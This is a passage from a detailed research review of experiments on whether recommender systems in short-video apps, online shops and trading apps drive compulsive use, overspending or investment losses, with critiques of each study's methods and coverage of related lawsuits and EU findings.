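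*What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week trial with 612 people in the EU, in which switching personalisation off significantly reduced problematic use of TikTok. This is the most direct evidence that personalisation adds to compulsion, because questionnaires on problematic use typically measure symptoms rather than hours of use. Switching personalisation off had no measurable effect on mental health or affective polarisation.

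*Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a conference abstract, seems to describe the same trial while it was under way. One group disabled personalisation and another used TikTok as normal, which addresses the main weakness of the Amsterdam study. The abstract gives a sample of 700, so if it is the same trial, about one in eight participants is missing from the final analysis.

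With two equal groups and no adjustment for earlier answers, a trial of 612 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. Four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations, so this trial could easily have missed a mental health benefit of that size. The result on problematic use relies on self-reports from participants who knew they had switched something off, and they may have felt more in control simply because they had taken that step.

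### The Douyin experiments

Juanjuan Meng of Peking University and colleagues have run two trials on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The trials compare people who use the app normally with people who lose personalisation and people who stop using the app. With the third group, the researchers can also compare an unpersonalised feed with no feed.

Results are available only for the first trial, in the talk abstract *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, which gives no numbers. After four weeks without personalisation, people continued to use Douyin less than the control group. They also reported working or studying more efficiently, and had a more negative attitude towards the app. People who had stopped using Douyin returned to their usual level of use and reported worse mental health. Neither group changed in cognitive ability or polarisation.

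A weakened habit is a doubtful explanation for the lasting fall in use. Four weeks without Douyin should weaken a habit at least as much as four weeks with a duller, unpersonalised feed, yet only the group with the unpersonalised feed used the app less afterwards. The recommender system's lack of recent data can't easily explain the difference either, because people who quit gave it no new data. People who saw the unpersonalised feed may have come to think less of the app, while those who quit may just have missed it.

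The difference between the groups could also be chance. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao et al., 2022), the trial's registration, lists a planned sample of 75 people per group, which is enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 standard deviations or more. A real effect of half that size could easily be statistically significant in one group and not in the other. The registry lists the trial as completed but has no paper attached.

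The second trial, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao et al., 2025), is larger but has no posted results. The registered plan was for 750 people, 250 in each group, with treatment from 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. That sample could detect effects of about 0.25 standard deviations.

*Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, an analysis plan by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes a treatment that removes more than personalisation. Participants are paid 10 yuan a week to log out of their accounts and use Douyin as guests. They lose easy access to friends and followed accounts as well as the personalised feed, and may stop getting some notifications. The researchers check eight times a day whether participants' accounts are online, but these checks miss guest viewing. They also collect weekly screenshots of screen time, which include it. They plan to follow everyone for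 four more weeks and ask whether the recommendations had become less engaging after the first month. The answers should help show whether any lasting fall in use comes from a change in the user or in the feed.

### Patience, and trials without results

Another measure of self-control is how willing people are to wait for a reward. Gong, Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, report that students became more patient when they turned off recommendations on their short-video apps. The effect appeared only in men, which the researchers attribute to men's preference for more stimulating videos.

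Everyone in their laboratory experiment watched for the same fixed time, so the difference in patience could not come from some students watching longer. But the researchers registered the study in May 2025, two years after it ended, so the registration can't show that they had planned to compare men and women. The experiment also measured patience in a choice about money, which differs from being able to put down a phone.

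Other trials have been registered but have not reported results. In *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) planned to tell some of 1,200 Douyin users that turning off personalisation can curb overuse, and then see whether they turned it off. This would show whether people who are free to choose want the duller feed. They also planned to study why some people turn personalisation back on. Doing so would suggest a self-control problem if those people had wanted to keep it off.

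Recording people's use can change it. *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation*, a planned trial with students, includes a way to check for this. Android users will send a screenshot of their screen time every week, while iPhone users will send only one at the end. If both groups respond in the same way, weekly monitoring is unlikely to explain the response, although Android and iPhone users may differ in other ways.

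### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

A recommender system can also undermine an attempt to help people stop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that one of China's largest short-video apps ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The app randomly put 10% of its users in a treatment group. When they watched between 1 am and 5 am, the ranking added a bonus to the score of each reminder:

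score = usual score for this viewer + bonus

The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear and ended once the user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. A reminder reached 18.5% of the treatment users and 2.3% of the control users.

The treatment group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and its total use by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign ended. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and then the difference disappeared.

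Luo and colleagues think the recommender system learned from people's responses to the clips:

1. The system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and had little chance to correct the mistake.
2. The bonus put a celebrity's reminder into their feeds.
3. Some people watched it. The system treated their viewing as evidence of interest, whatever the celebrity was telling them to do.
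4. When the system next updated its estimates, it recommended more videos of the kinds that celebrity fans tend to watch, and people stayed longer.

Because users were assigned at random, there is good evidence that the campaign increased use. As expected, nothing changed for people who never opened the app at night, or for live-stream viewing, which the video ranking does not control. The regressions treat each user's eight days as independent observations, which makes the results look more precise than they are. But even if each user's days were identical, the margins of error would be only about 2.8 times as large, and both increases would remain clearly significant.

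The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Only about 16% of the treatment group received a reminder because of the bonus. If they account for the whole increase, their late-night use rose by 93% of the average user's. That figure exaggerates the change, because the average includes the third of users who were never on the app at night. Measured against the average for those who were, the rise is nearer 60%. That would still be a startling response to one short clip, and the researchers call the effects unusually large for such a small change to the feed.

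The evidence that the system learned is weaker than the evidence that use increased. After the campaign, users' feeds shifted towards categories popular with celebrity fans, but the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% of its previous level, compared with 3.9% for gaming videos. People who stay up later may simply watch more gaming videos, so the extra viewing could have caused the new mix. Luo and colleagues reply that a stronger habit would have repeated people's old viewing patterns, leaving the mix across 38 categories unchanged. They also expected the feeds of people with a moderate interest in celebrities to change most. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

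The experiment did not measure whether people wanted the extra viewing. Some may have lost sleep they needed, while others may have been awake anyway and found better videos. Both groups also had ordinary ranking, so the experiment does not show how much late-night use personalisation causes in general. It does show that a platform can't assume a well-meant message will reduce use, and that a one-week test would have missed most of the later effects.

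### What happens when users press "not interested"

Users can also try to change what TikTok recommends by using its "not interested" button, which they reach by holding a finger on a video or opening the share menu. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the button with automated accounts on simulated Android phones.

The accounts first searched for cooking, fitness or sports-betting videos and watched 25 of them. They then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the chosen topic and skipping the rest. In one example for each topic, 38% to 45% of the feed was soon on that topic, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

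The researchers then copied accounts by sending TikTok the same viewing history from new ones. Copies of a single account could behave differently from that point on, which showed what each behaviour did to the feed. In a test with cooking videos, the accounts scrolled through another 200 videos each:

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking share of its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
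| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "not interested" | 4.75% |

The button cut the number of cooking videos by 84% compared with continuing to watch, to about as many as an unpersonalised account received. The accounts pressed it only about ten times in 200 videos. It worked even though they watched each video before rejecting it, which is itself a sign of interest.

The team next ran the experiment five times for each topic and added a stage in which some accounts stopped rejecting the topic. Accounts that had skipped its videos began watching them again, and accounts that had used the button kept watching but stopped pressing it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if one of these accounts then received significantly more of the topic than a matching account that kept rejecting it.

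| Topic | Button worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The word "relapse" may make TikTok's response sound worse than it is. Every account that relapsed was watching the topic's videos, and the researchers did not test what happens to someone who stops pressing the button and skips the videos instead. Someone who has started to enjoy cooking again would want the feed to respond, but someone trying to stop gambling might watch one betting video in a weak moment and then receive more. The system can't distinguish these two people by their viewing alone. Betting may have returned less often because betting videos are rarer, which gave those accounts fewer chances to watch them.

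These accounts were far more consistent than people are, since they followed one topic and never liked, shared or commented on anything. Kaplan and colleagues say their results do not contradict users who find the button useless, because a measurable change can still be smaller than they expected.

The button also addresses unwanted topics rather than compulsive use. Someone who wants to spend less time on TikTok has no particular topic to reject, and if the button replaces cooking videos with ones they like better, they may watch for longer.

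### What donated watch histories add

Watch histories from real people can show how their use develops over months, which automated accounts can't. The Washington Post collected six months of TikTok watch histories from more than 1,100 volunteers, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing*. About 90% of what they watched came from TikTok's recommendations and 10% from creators they followed. Many participants' daily viewing time roughly doubled over the six months. Heavier users opened the app more often and swiped faster.

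With no control group, these records don't show that the recommendations caused the increase. Viewing might have grown because the system learned people's tastes, friends joined, or an election was approaching. The sample may also exaggerate the trend, because people who tried TikTok and gave it up were probably less likely to donate six months of history.

Frequent sessions and fast swiping are also ambiguous signs of compulsion. People may swipe quickly because they are restless or because the recommendations are poor. TikTok's archive does not record how long they watched each video or when they pressed "not interested", which would help show why they swiped. Psychologists interviewed for the investigation warned against equating heavy use with addiction, though they said the app's design makes self-control difficult. TikTok pointed to its screen-time limits and feed filters but did not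 comment directly on the findings.

### Ranking, scrolling and notifications

Personalised ranking is only one of the features that might keep people on an app. Infinite scroll removes the end of the page, where a reader might otherwise stop, autoplay starts the next video without a decision from the viewer, and notifications bring people back. A study of total time on TikTok measures the combined effect of all these features.

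The trials that switch personalisation off isolate its effect better than most other evidence here. TikTok users in the Amsterdam and EU trials could still scroll without end, so infinite scroll can't explain the difference between feeds. The Douyin trials isolate the effect less well because logging out changes more than personalisation alone. Like Kalra's experiment, all of these trials measure the effect of personalisation, not of engagement ranking as a whole.

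The features may also strengthen each other. The invented figures below show how many minutes a day someone watches beyond what they had planned:

| | Infinite scroll | A stop after every 20 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised feed | 30 | 12 |
| Unpersonalised feed | 15 | 10 |

Here personalisation adds 15 minutes of unwanted viewing when the scroll is infinite but only 2 when the app has regular stops. Adding stops would reduce unwanted viewing slightly more than removing personalisation would, and people would keep the videos they like. A trial could measure this by randomly assigning people to all four versions. Changing only the ranking would show the effect of personalisation only with the app's existing scrolling and notifications.

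In the TikTok records that Yang and colleagues studied, users who were probably addicted came back more often but stayed hardly any longer each time. Infinite scroll acts mainly during a session, so it can't easily explain why they returned more often. Notifications or the expectation of finding something good might explain it. The Amsterdam participants opened TikTok less often with a less personalised feed, which suggests that ranking affects how often people return as well as how long they stay.

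### An experiment inside TikTok

Some of what outsiders know about platforms' own experiments comes from leaked or disclosed documents. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* describes one such experiment, which Bloomberg first reported. TikTok withheld its safeguard against recommending long runs of distressing videos from a control group. US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal said this group included millions of Americans, some of them children, and that the company wanted to know whether the protection would hurt its finances.

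A young user in the control group, Chase Nasca, died by suicide in February 2022. According to an internal document, he had watched 7,563 videos in the last two weeks of his life, about 540 a day, and 73% of them had themes such as sadness, depression and personal struggles. Android Authority reported that an internal review had concluded that measures to prevent this had not taken effect on his account "by design". Congress had asked TikTok whether testing its algorithms had ever harmed users, and the company answered in writing that its guidelines applied to all content.

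TikTok's experiment concerned distressing content rather than compulsive use. One person's history can't show what the recommendations caused, since someone in distress may seek out sad videos. But TikTok randomly assigned a very large number of people, so comparing the two groups could show whether the safeguard reduced viewing time, late-night use or attempts to quit. The published accounts of the experiment do not give those results.

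### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The plaintiff, K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded $6 million.

The claim rested on how the companies had designed their own products, which matters because Section 230, a US law, gives platforms broad protection from liability for what their users post. *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators* explains that the lawsuit went beyond the hosting of content and accused the companies of manufacturing addiction, partly through their recommender systems. Hoang, who wrote the article, is a critic of those systems and runs Tournesol, a non-profit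 alternative.

Meta and YouTube asked the judge to set the verdict aside or grant a new trial, according to MyNewsLA's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). The judge refused on 9 June. The companies then appealed, as Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in mid-July, so the verdict stands but is not final.

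The case was a bellwether trial, which may guide how courts and companies handle similar claims. The jury had to decide whether the companies were responsible for harm to one person, K.G.M. It did not have to estimate how many other users suffer such harm, or how much of K.G.M.'s harm came from ranking and how much from other features. The verdict does not show that the services harm the average user, and a successful appeal on a point of law would not show that they are harmless.

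### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission can act on risks to users in general without proving harm to a particular person. On 6 February 2026, it published a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. According to Hoang, the Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommender system, and said TikTok had not taken reasonable and effective measures against the risks. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that constantly rewarding users with new content can put them into "autopilot mode".

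The Commission wants TikTok to change the design, and can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it confirms the breach. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them.

Mbioh, of Kent Law School, argues that the Digital Services Act assumes particular interface features trigger harmful behaviour. He thinks addiction instead emerges from the interaction of people, their social lives and technology. The Douyin trial offers some support for his view, since people who left the app for four weeks reported worse mental health and went back to their usual use. But removing a feature could still help even if it is only one of several causes.

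In November, the European Commission made a further preliminary finding that concerns the recommender system itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* refers to a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed leads people into more and more of the same kind of material. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that the Commission was especially worried about young people and vulnerable adults who repeatedly see videos that can damage their mental health. Dittmer wants binding rules on design instead of piecemeal fixes.

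Both findings were still preliminary in November. The February case is about compulsive use but covers ranking as one feature among several, while the November case is specifically about ranking but focuses on harmful content. If TikTok has to change its design, it could provide the missing evidence by introducing regular stops and an unpersonalised feed separately, for randomly chosen users. This would show how much each change reduces the viewing that people regret.

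## Do recommendations make shoppers spend more or choose worse?

Recommender systems in online shops can cost people money. A recommendation can make people buy more, which is a loss only if they regret it. It can also lead them to pay more than necessary for the same item, or to choose a worse item than they could have had for the same price. The shop records a sale in every case, so sales figures alone can't be used to tell whether the buyer lost anything.

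### How a recommendation changes a choice

A recommendation can draw attention to an item and change what people believe about it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that suggests films but does not stream them. For each of 1,006 users, they took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them into sets of three with similar predictions. In each set, they randomly assigned one film to be eligible for recommendation, one to appear only in surveys and one to be a control. The surveys showed a film's title and poster and asked how much the user expected to like it, which drew attention to the film without recommending it.

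Over about six months, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the survey films and 3.2% of the films in the recommendation group. These figures cover only sets in which at least one film had been shown. On this measure, attention alone explains about a tenth of the effect. On a looser measure, which counts a film as watched whenever a user rates it, the shares are 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%, and attention explains nearly half. The stricter measure is probably better, since a survey can remind people to rate a film they saw years ago.

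The evidence that recommendations changed beliefs is weaker. On average, they did not make users measurably more certain about a film or bring their expectations closer to the site's prediction. They did both for films that users had been very unsure about. They also raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. But users could click on recommended films on the home page, and the survey offered no such link, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from convenience.

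The order of a list also influences what people examine. Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018) used an experiment in which Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. Position affected which hotels people looked at, but not whether they booked a hotel once they had looked at it. A ranking can therefore lead people to a worse purchase without distorting their judgement, because they never see the better option.

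Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found that the ratings a recommender system displayed influenced the ratings people then gave, according to Yuan, Chen and colleagues in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*. In later laboratory experiments, Adomavicius's team assigned star ratings to songs at random and found that the ratings changed how much people were willing to pay. Being willing to pay more isn't a loss in itself, but it becomes one if the shop charges more as a result, or if the rating persuades someone to buy a song that they then find isn't worth the price.

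### Rankings that favour the seller

Researchers can rarely see what a shop's ranking is designed to achieve, so some have built their own rankings. Human and Jones (2024), in *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, ran a simulated headphone shop for the UK government's science and technology department. They asked 8,009 British adults which features they wanted and how much they would pay, then randomly assigned them to one of eight versions of the shop, each with the same 432 products. The versions used four rankings between them, and some added elements such as "sponsored" labels. The researchers used a score based on each person's answers to determine which product suited them best.

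| Ranking | Chose the best-scoring product | Average spending compared with that product's price |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 2.6% | £15.60 less |
| Buyer's stated preferences and budget | 19.3% | £3.41 more |
| Preferences, but favouring dearer products | 6.6% | £7.96 more |
| Household income only | 1.5% | £17.17 more |

The second and third rankings give the fairest comparison, because both took account of people's preferences and budgets. Favouring more expensive products cut the share of people who chose the best-scoring product by about two-thirds and raised average spending by £4.55. The income ranking looks even worse, but some of the £17.17 may be because its users had no spending limit, while everyone else had to stay within 5% of their stated maximum.

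The effect of the commercial ranking also depends on what it is compared with. Compared with a random order, it made people spend £23.56 more but brought their choices closer to what they had said they wanted. Of those who had spent too little under the random order, 70% said they would switch to the more expensive, best-scoring product when they saw it.

The score is an imperfect measure of what people wanted. The buyer-focused ranking sorted products by the same score that the researchers used to judge the choices, so it was almost bound to do best. Even so, four in five people did not choose the product it ranked first. Across the trial, 43% of those who had not chosen their best-scoring product preferred to keep what they had picked. Human and Jones found similar results when they left these people out. But the "overspend" doesn't mean that people paid more for the same headphones, since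 a more expensive pair may have had better sound than the buyer had asked for.

Human and Jones estimate that the commercial ranking could cost British headphone buyers £46 million a year, about 9% of a £490 million market. This assumes that every buyer would otherwise have seen the ideal ranking and would respond as the study's participants did. The participants spent imaginary money and received about 70p for taking part.

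Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, used real money and a cleaner measure of value. The 284 American participants chose between lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. Schleef measured each person's attitude to risk and used it to calculate how much they should value each lottery. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by that value. The other subtracted each lottery's expected cost to the "platform" from that value, so it favoured lotteries that the person would like but that paid out little. For example, a cautious person might be equally happy with a near-certain $5 and a riskier lottery that pays $6 on average. The second algorithm would rank the near-certain $5 higher because it costs the platform $1 less.

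Participants made ten choices with each algorithm. They knew when the algorithm changed, but not what either one was designed to do. They picked the top-ranked lottery 44.6% of the time when the ranking favoured them and 21.3% when it favoured the platform, so they partly adapted. The average payout of the lotteries they chose still fell by $0.70, from about $6, under the platform's ranking, which is the loss for someone neutral about risk. Each algorithm showed only its top ten of twenty lotteries, so participants could not avoid the loss by searching further down, as a patient shopper sometimes can.

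Schleef then let people pay to improve their chance of getting one of the algorithms in a final round. On average they spent $0.14 to favour the one that served their interests, and the amount barely depended on how much they stood to gain. Schleef concludes that offering people a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them. The test is weak, however, because paying was not worthwhile for anyone. The $0.14 raised the chance of getting the good algorithm by 7 percentage points, which was worth about $0.05 to a risk-neutral person. Someone who understood both algorithms perfectly would have paid nothing, whether their gain was large or small. A test with a lower price would better show whether people can recognise a ranking that works against them.

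### What personalised rankings do in real shops

Real shops have a reason to limit bad recommendations, because customers who keep getting them may leave. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a trial at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where Zuber works. From January 2020 to December 2021, 9 million shoppers saw either rankings based on their own browsing or a general list of bestsellers.

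Among 635,267 people who looked at dining chairs on Wayfair, personalisation raised the odds of a purchase by 1.4%, revenue per shopper by 2.1% and profit per shopper by 1.5%. The average price per purchase was only 0.5% higher, and profit per purchase did not differ significantly (up 0.4%, with an interval from roughly −0.2% to 1.0%). Personalisation therefore made people buy slightly more from Wayfair, but there was little sign that it steered them to chairs with higher profit margins.

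The evidence that shoppers chose better with personalised rankings is weaker than Korganbekova and Zuber suggest. They report that shoppers who saw these rankings were 10% less likely to return a purchase, but that figure covers only products the ranking selected for the buyer. For those products, it implies a return rate of about 5.6% instead of 6.1%. The same shoppers returned their other purchases about as often as the control group did. People who buy a personalised product may have clearer tastes, and might have returned fewer purchases anyway. Comparing returns across all purchases in the two groups would be a fairer test.

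Buyers who saw personalised rankings also had 2% to 4% higher odds of buying again within periods of 30 to 500 days. Korganbekova and Zuber take this as a sign of satisfaction, because people often try one or two chairs before ordering the rest. But these buyers also kept seeing those rankings, which may have made it easier to find the same chair again.

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov's *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* also uses a randomised experiment at Wayfair, and comes closer to measuring the benefit to shoppers. Personalised rankings led people to search and buy more than a bestseller list did. The researchers used a model of shoppers' behaviour to infer what the retailer's ranking was optimised for. They found that it gave some weight to profit but still substantially increased consumer surplus. This fits the simulated headphone shop, where a ranking with a commercial bias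 served people better than a random one but worse than one designed only for them.

Greminger's *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) offers a reason why shops' and buyers' interests often overlap. A shop that wants to maximise the number of sales has to put products that people value near the top, which also helps buyers. A shop that maximises revenue or profit has more reason to favour expensive products.

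Yuan and colleagues studied a very large shopping platform that, on one day in summer 2019, stopped using personal data to choose home-page recommendations for some of 555,800 customers. These customers clicked on 1.1% of recommended products, compared with 4.5% in the control group, and spent 81% less through recommendations. But they also spent 6.4% more through the search bar, which made up for 53% of the lost sales, so roughly half of the sales that personalisation seemed to produce would have happened anyway. Together these figures imply that total spending through the two routes fell by only about 5%.

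The other half were not necessarily impulse purchases, since some customers may have failed to find what they needed, bought it elsewhere or waited until the next day. But the experiment suggests that recommendations can create demand as well as serve it. When the platform didn't use personal data, it showed far more groceries and furniture, and customers then viewed about 20% more of these products through search.

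All of these trials may miss a general rise in prices caused by personalisation, because sellers generally charge both groups in a trial the same. Schleef cites two studies that make such a rise a serious possibility. In a trial on a video service, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that demand for prominently displayed films was less sensitive to price. In a model by Kaye (2024), personalisation matches buyers with products they like better, and sellers respond by raising their prices until the benefit to buyers disappears. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical study of AI shopping assistants, shows that buyers can lose even when prices fall, because they end up with products they value less.

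### Are targeted adverts good deals?

Advertising companies argue that restricting targeted adverts would harm consumers (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*). To test whether targeting helps people, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti had participants assess products from three sources: adverts targeted at them, adverts targeted at other people, and an ordinary web search for competing products (*Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, 2022). The researchers also recorded prices and independent ratings of the vendors. In a talk of the same title, Acquisti pointed out that people click more often on targeted adverts, but that this mainly shows the adverts save them searching, not that they end up better off.

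Jiang, who discussed the study, summarised it as finding that targeted adverts led to lower-quality vendors and potentially to higher prices. Digital Content Next's *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers* (2023) describes a later version, which had 489 people in its first study. It adds that participants were less familiar with the vendors and thought the products were of lower quality. Digital Content Next represents publishers, who have an interest in how advertising is regulated.

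Comparing targeted adverts with search results shows whether a better deal was available. That is the right test for someone who was already looking for the product, but someone who would never have searched for it would otherwise have bought nothing. Measuring the effect of targeting itself requires a comparison with the untargeted adverts. The participants judged products without buying them, so the study can't show how much money people lose. Most of the possible losses, such as a higher price or poor service, are smaller than those from a fraudulent advert.

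Facebook has run a much longer experiment, in which a random 0.5% of users see no adverts. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked more than 50,000 people with and without adverts how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The typical answer was about $32, and the two groups did not differ significantly, even though the study was large enough to reliably detect a gap of about $3. Either the adverts bother people very little, or useful ones make up for the nuisance. But people who value Facebook highly can still overpay for something they saw advertised there, which these valuations would not reveal.

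### Regret, debt and household spending

None of these experiments measured debt or a household's total spending. Returns and repeat purchases at Wayfair come closest to measuring regret, but people often keep purchases they regret because returning them is a nuisance. Human and Jones worry that rankings could push people with "buy now, pay later" credit into overspending, but their participants did not borrow.

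A shop's own records don't show how much more people spend overall. If Wayfair earns 2.1% more per shopper by selling chairs that people would otherwise have bought from a competitor, those people's total spending may not have changed. If they would otherwise have kept their old chairs, they have spent more, and whether that is a harm depends on whether they are glad they bought the new ones. Researchers could find out by asking participants in a ranking trial to share their bank records and, some months later, to say which purchases they would make again.

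They would also need to measure how spending changed in different households, because a small average rise could come from a few that spent far more. In the headphone experiment, the people who overspent most tended to be older, rural and less confident online. That pattern comes from an exploratory analysis of purchases made with imaginary money, and nobody has tested whether the same people overspend most in real shops.

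## Do app rankings and prompts make investors and gamblers lose money?

Researchers can measure an investor's loss by comparing what one investment earned with what a similar one earned over the same days. Shopping lacks such an outside standard, because a shopper can be glad to have bought the more expensive chair, while few savers want a lower return for the same risk. Trading apps otherwise work much like shops. They list products that are popular or rising fast, send customers messages about them, and often earn more when customers trade more.

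An app's users may earn poor returns even if the app doesn't cause them, because people who chase recent winners may choose both an app full of lists and investments that later fall. The most convincing studies compare nearly identical investments, only some of which the app displayed.

### Funds just above and just below a cut-off

In *The Dark Side of Algorithms?*, Zhu, He and Hu (2023) studied a large Chinese e-commerce platform that sells mutual funds. When a customer looked at a fund, the page also showed the five funds of the same type with the highest returns over the past year. This recommender system did not rank funds by predicted engagement, but employees told the researchers that its purpose was to encourage frequent trading.

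The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and below a threshold. The page showed the funds ranked fourth and fifth but not those ranked sixth and seventh. If customers were only chasing high returns, purchases should decline gradually down the ranking, so a sudden drop after fifth place is evidence that the display mattered. Purchases did not differ significantly between fourth and fifth place, or between sixth and seventh. A fixed rule determined which funds appeared, which avoids a confound on platforms where staff choose the listings and may pick funds they expect to do well or funds that pay the platform more.

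Zhu and colleagues studied the purchases of 10,000 randomly sampled customers in 2015 and 2016. They estimate that appearing on the page increased a fund's purchases by 3.4%, but the true figure may be much higher. The average fund in the comparison had only 0.34 purchases a day from these customers, and some had none. The researchers analysed the logarithm of purchases, which is undefined at zero, so they must have adjusted the numbers first, presumably by adding 1. In that case, the 3.4% is a rise in purchases plus one. For an average fund, that means about 0.046 extra purchases a day (1.34 × 0.034), a 13% increase.

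The same problem affects their finding that unsophisticated investors responded most. The estimated effect was 2.6% for customers with low incomes and little education, 0.6% for a middle group and 0.8% for the most sophisticated group. But the least sophisticated group contained 85% of the customers and made about 74% of the purchases whose returns the researchers tracked. Adding 1 shrinks the estimated effect more in a group that makes few purchases. The estimates would have been roughly 2.6%, 0.6% and 0.4% even if all three groups had increased their purchases by the same proportion, so the data don't show that unsophisticated investors were easier to influence.

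The researchers then tracked each purchase until the customer sold, and compared its return with the average for funds of the same type. In the least sophisticated group, recommended funds earned 0.055 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day less than funds that just missed the list, or about 0.2% a year. The other two groups had no significant loss, but their margins of error were too wide to show that they did better than the first group.

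The evidence on returns is also weaker than the evidence on purchases, because people who bought recommended funds may have differed from those who bought other funds. Customers in the least sophisticated group clicked 54 times on average in the week before buying a recommended fund, compared with 62 times before buying one that wasn't recommended. The recommendation may have made them search less, or it may have attracted hurried investors who would have done worse with any fund.

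### Robinhood's list of big movers

Robinhood, a commission-free American trading app, has a "Top Movers" list of the 20 stocks whose prices have changed most since the previous day's close. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied the list's influence in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, using regular counts of how many Robinhood users held each stock between May 2018 and August 2020.

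Stocks often reach such a list because of news, which could attract buyers even if the list did not exist. Barber and colleagues used two unusual features of the list to separate its effect from that of the news:

- **It mixes gains and losses.** Most financial sites list them separately and tend to display the gains more prominently. Robinhood users bought the biggest losers about as heavily as the biggest gainers, whereas retail investors in general (people trading on their own account) strongly preferred gainers. The list could explain this, but Robinhood may also attract more people who like to buy after a fall.
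- **It leaves out companies worth less than $300 million.** The researchers compared companies worth $300–350 million with companies worth $250–300 million whose share prices had moved by similar amounts. If two companies worth $295 million and $305 million both fall by 9% overnight, they should interest much the same bargain hunters, but only the larger one can appear on the list. Purchases by Robinhood users jumped at $300 million. They did not jump at $250 million, where the list has no threshold.

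The size threshold is good evidence that the list itself led people to buy. Like the Chinese fund list, this list is a ranking, but it is based on price changes instead of predicted engagement.

Robinhood users also concentrated their buying in fewer stocks than retail investors in general. On an average day, ten stocks made up 35% of their net buying, compared with 24% for retail investors overall. Barber and colleagues counted a herding episode whenever a stock was among the 0.5% whose number of Robinhood holders grew fastest that day. In these 4,884 episodes, the stock rose by an average of 14% on the day, then did worse than the market by 4.7% over the next 20 trading days. In the 45 episodes where the number of holders grew by at least 750% in a day, the shortfall was 19.6%.

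The 4.7% doesn't measure what the list cost investors, because the researchers did not estimate how many of the episodes would have happened without it. News and discussion on Reddit can also start a rush to buy, and about 73% of the episodes matched ones the researchers found among retail investors in general. Stocks also often fall back after a sudden rise. When the researchers controlled for recent price changes, they still found a fall of 2.6% to 2.9% within five days, so ordinary reversals don't explain all of it.

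Robinhood users did not lose noticeably overall. Barber and colleagues found that the users' combined performance was not reliably different from what standard models of stock returns predict. The buying rushes were a small part of the app's activity. There were about nine a day, with an average of 1,100 new holders each, or roughly 10,000 new holdings a day on an app that had 13 million users by May 2020. People who bought in these rushes could have had serious losses that were still too small to show up in the total.

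### From extra purchases to a loss per user

The harm from a ranking depends on how many extra purchases it causes and how much worse those purchases do than what the buyers would otherwise have done with the money. In an invented example, 10,000 of an app's users would each put $1,000 into a fund without any recommendation. Recommending the fund increases purchases by 5%, or 500. Over the next year, the fund earns 3 percentage points less than the funds those 500 extra buyers would otherwise have chosen.

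loss per user = extra purchases × amount invested × shortfall in return ÷ number of users

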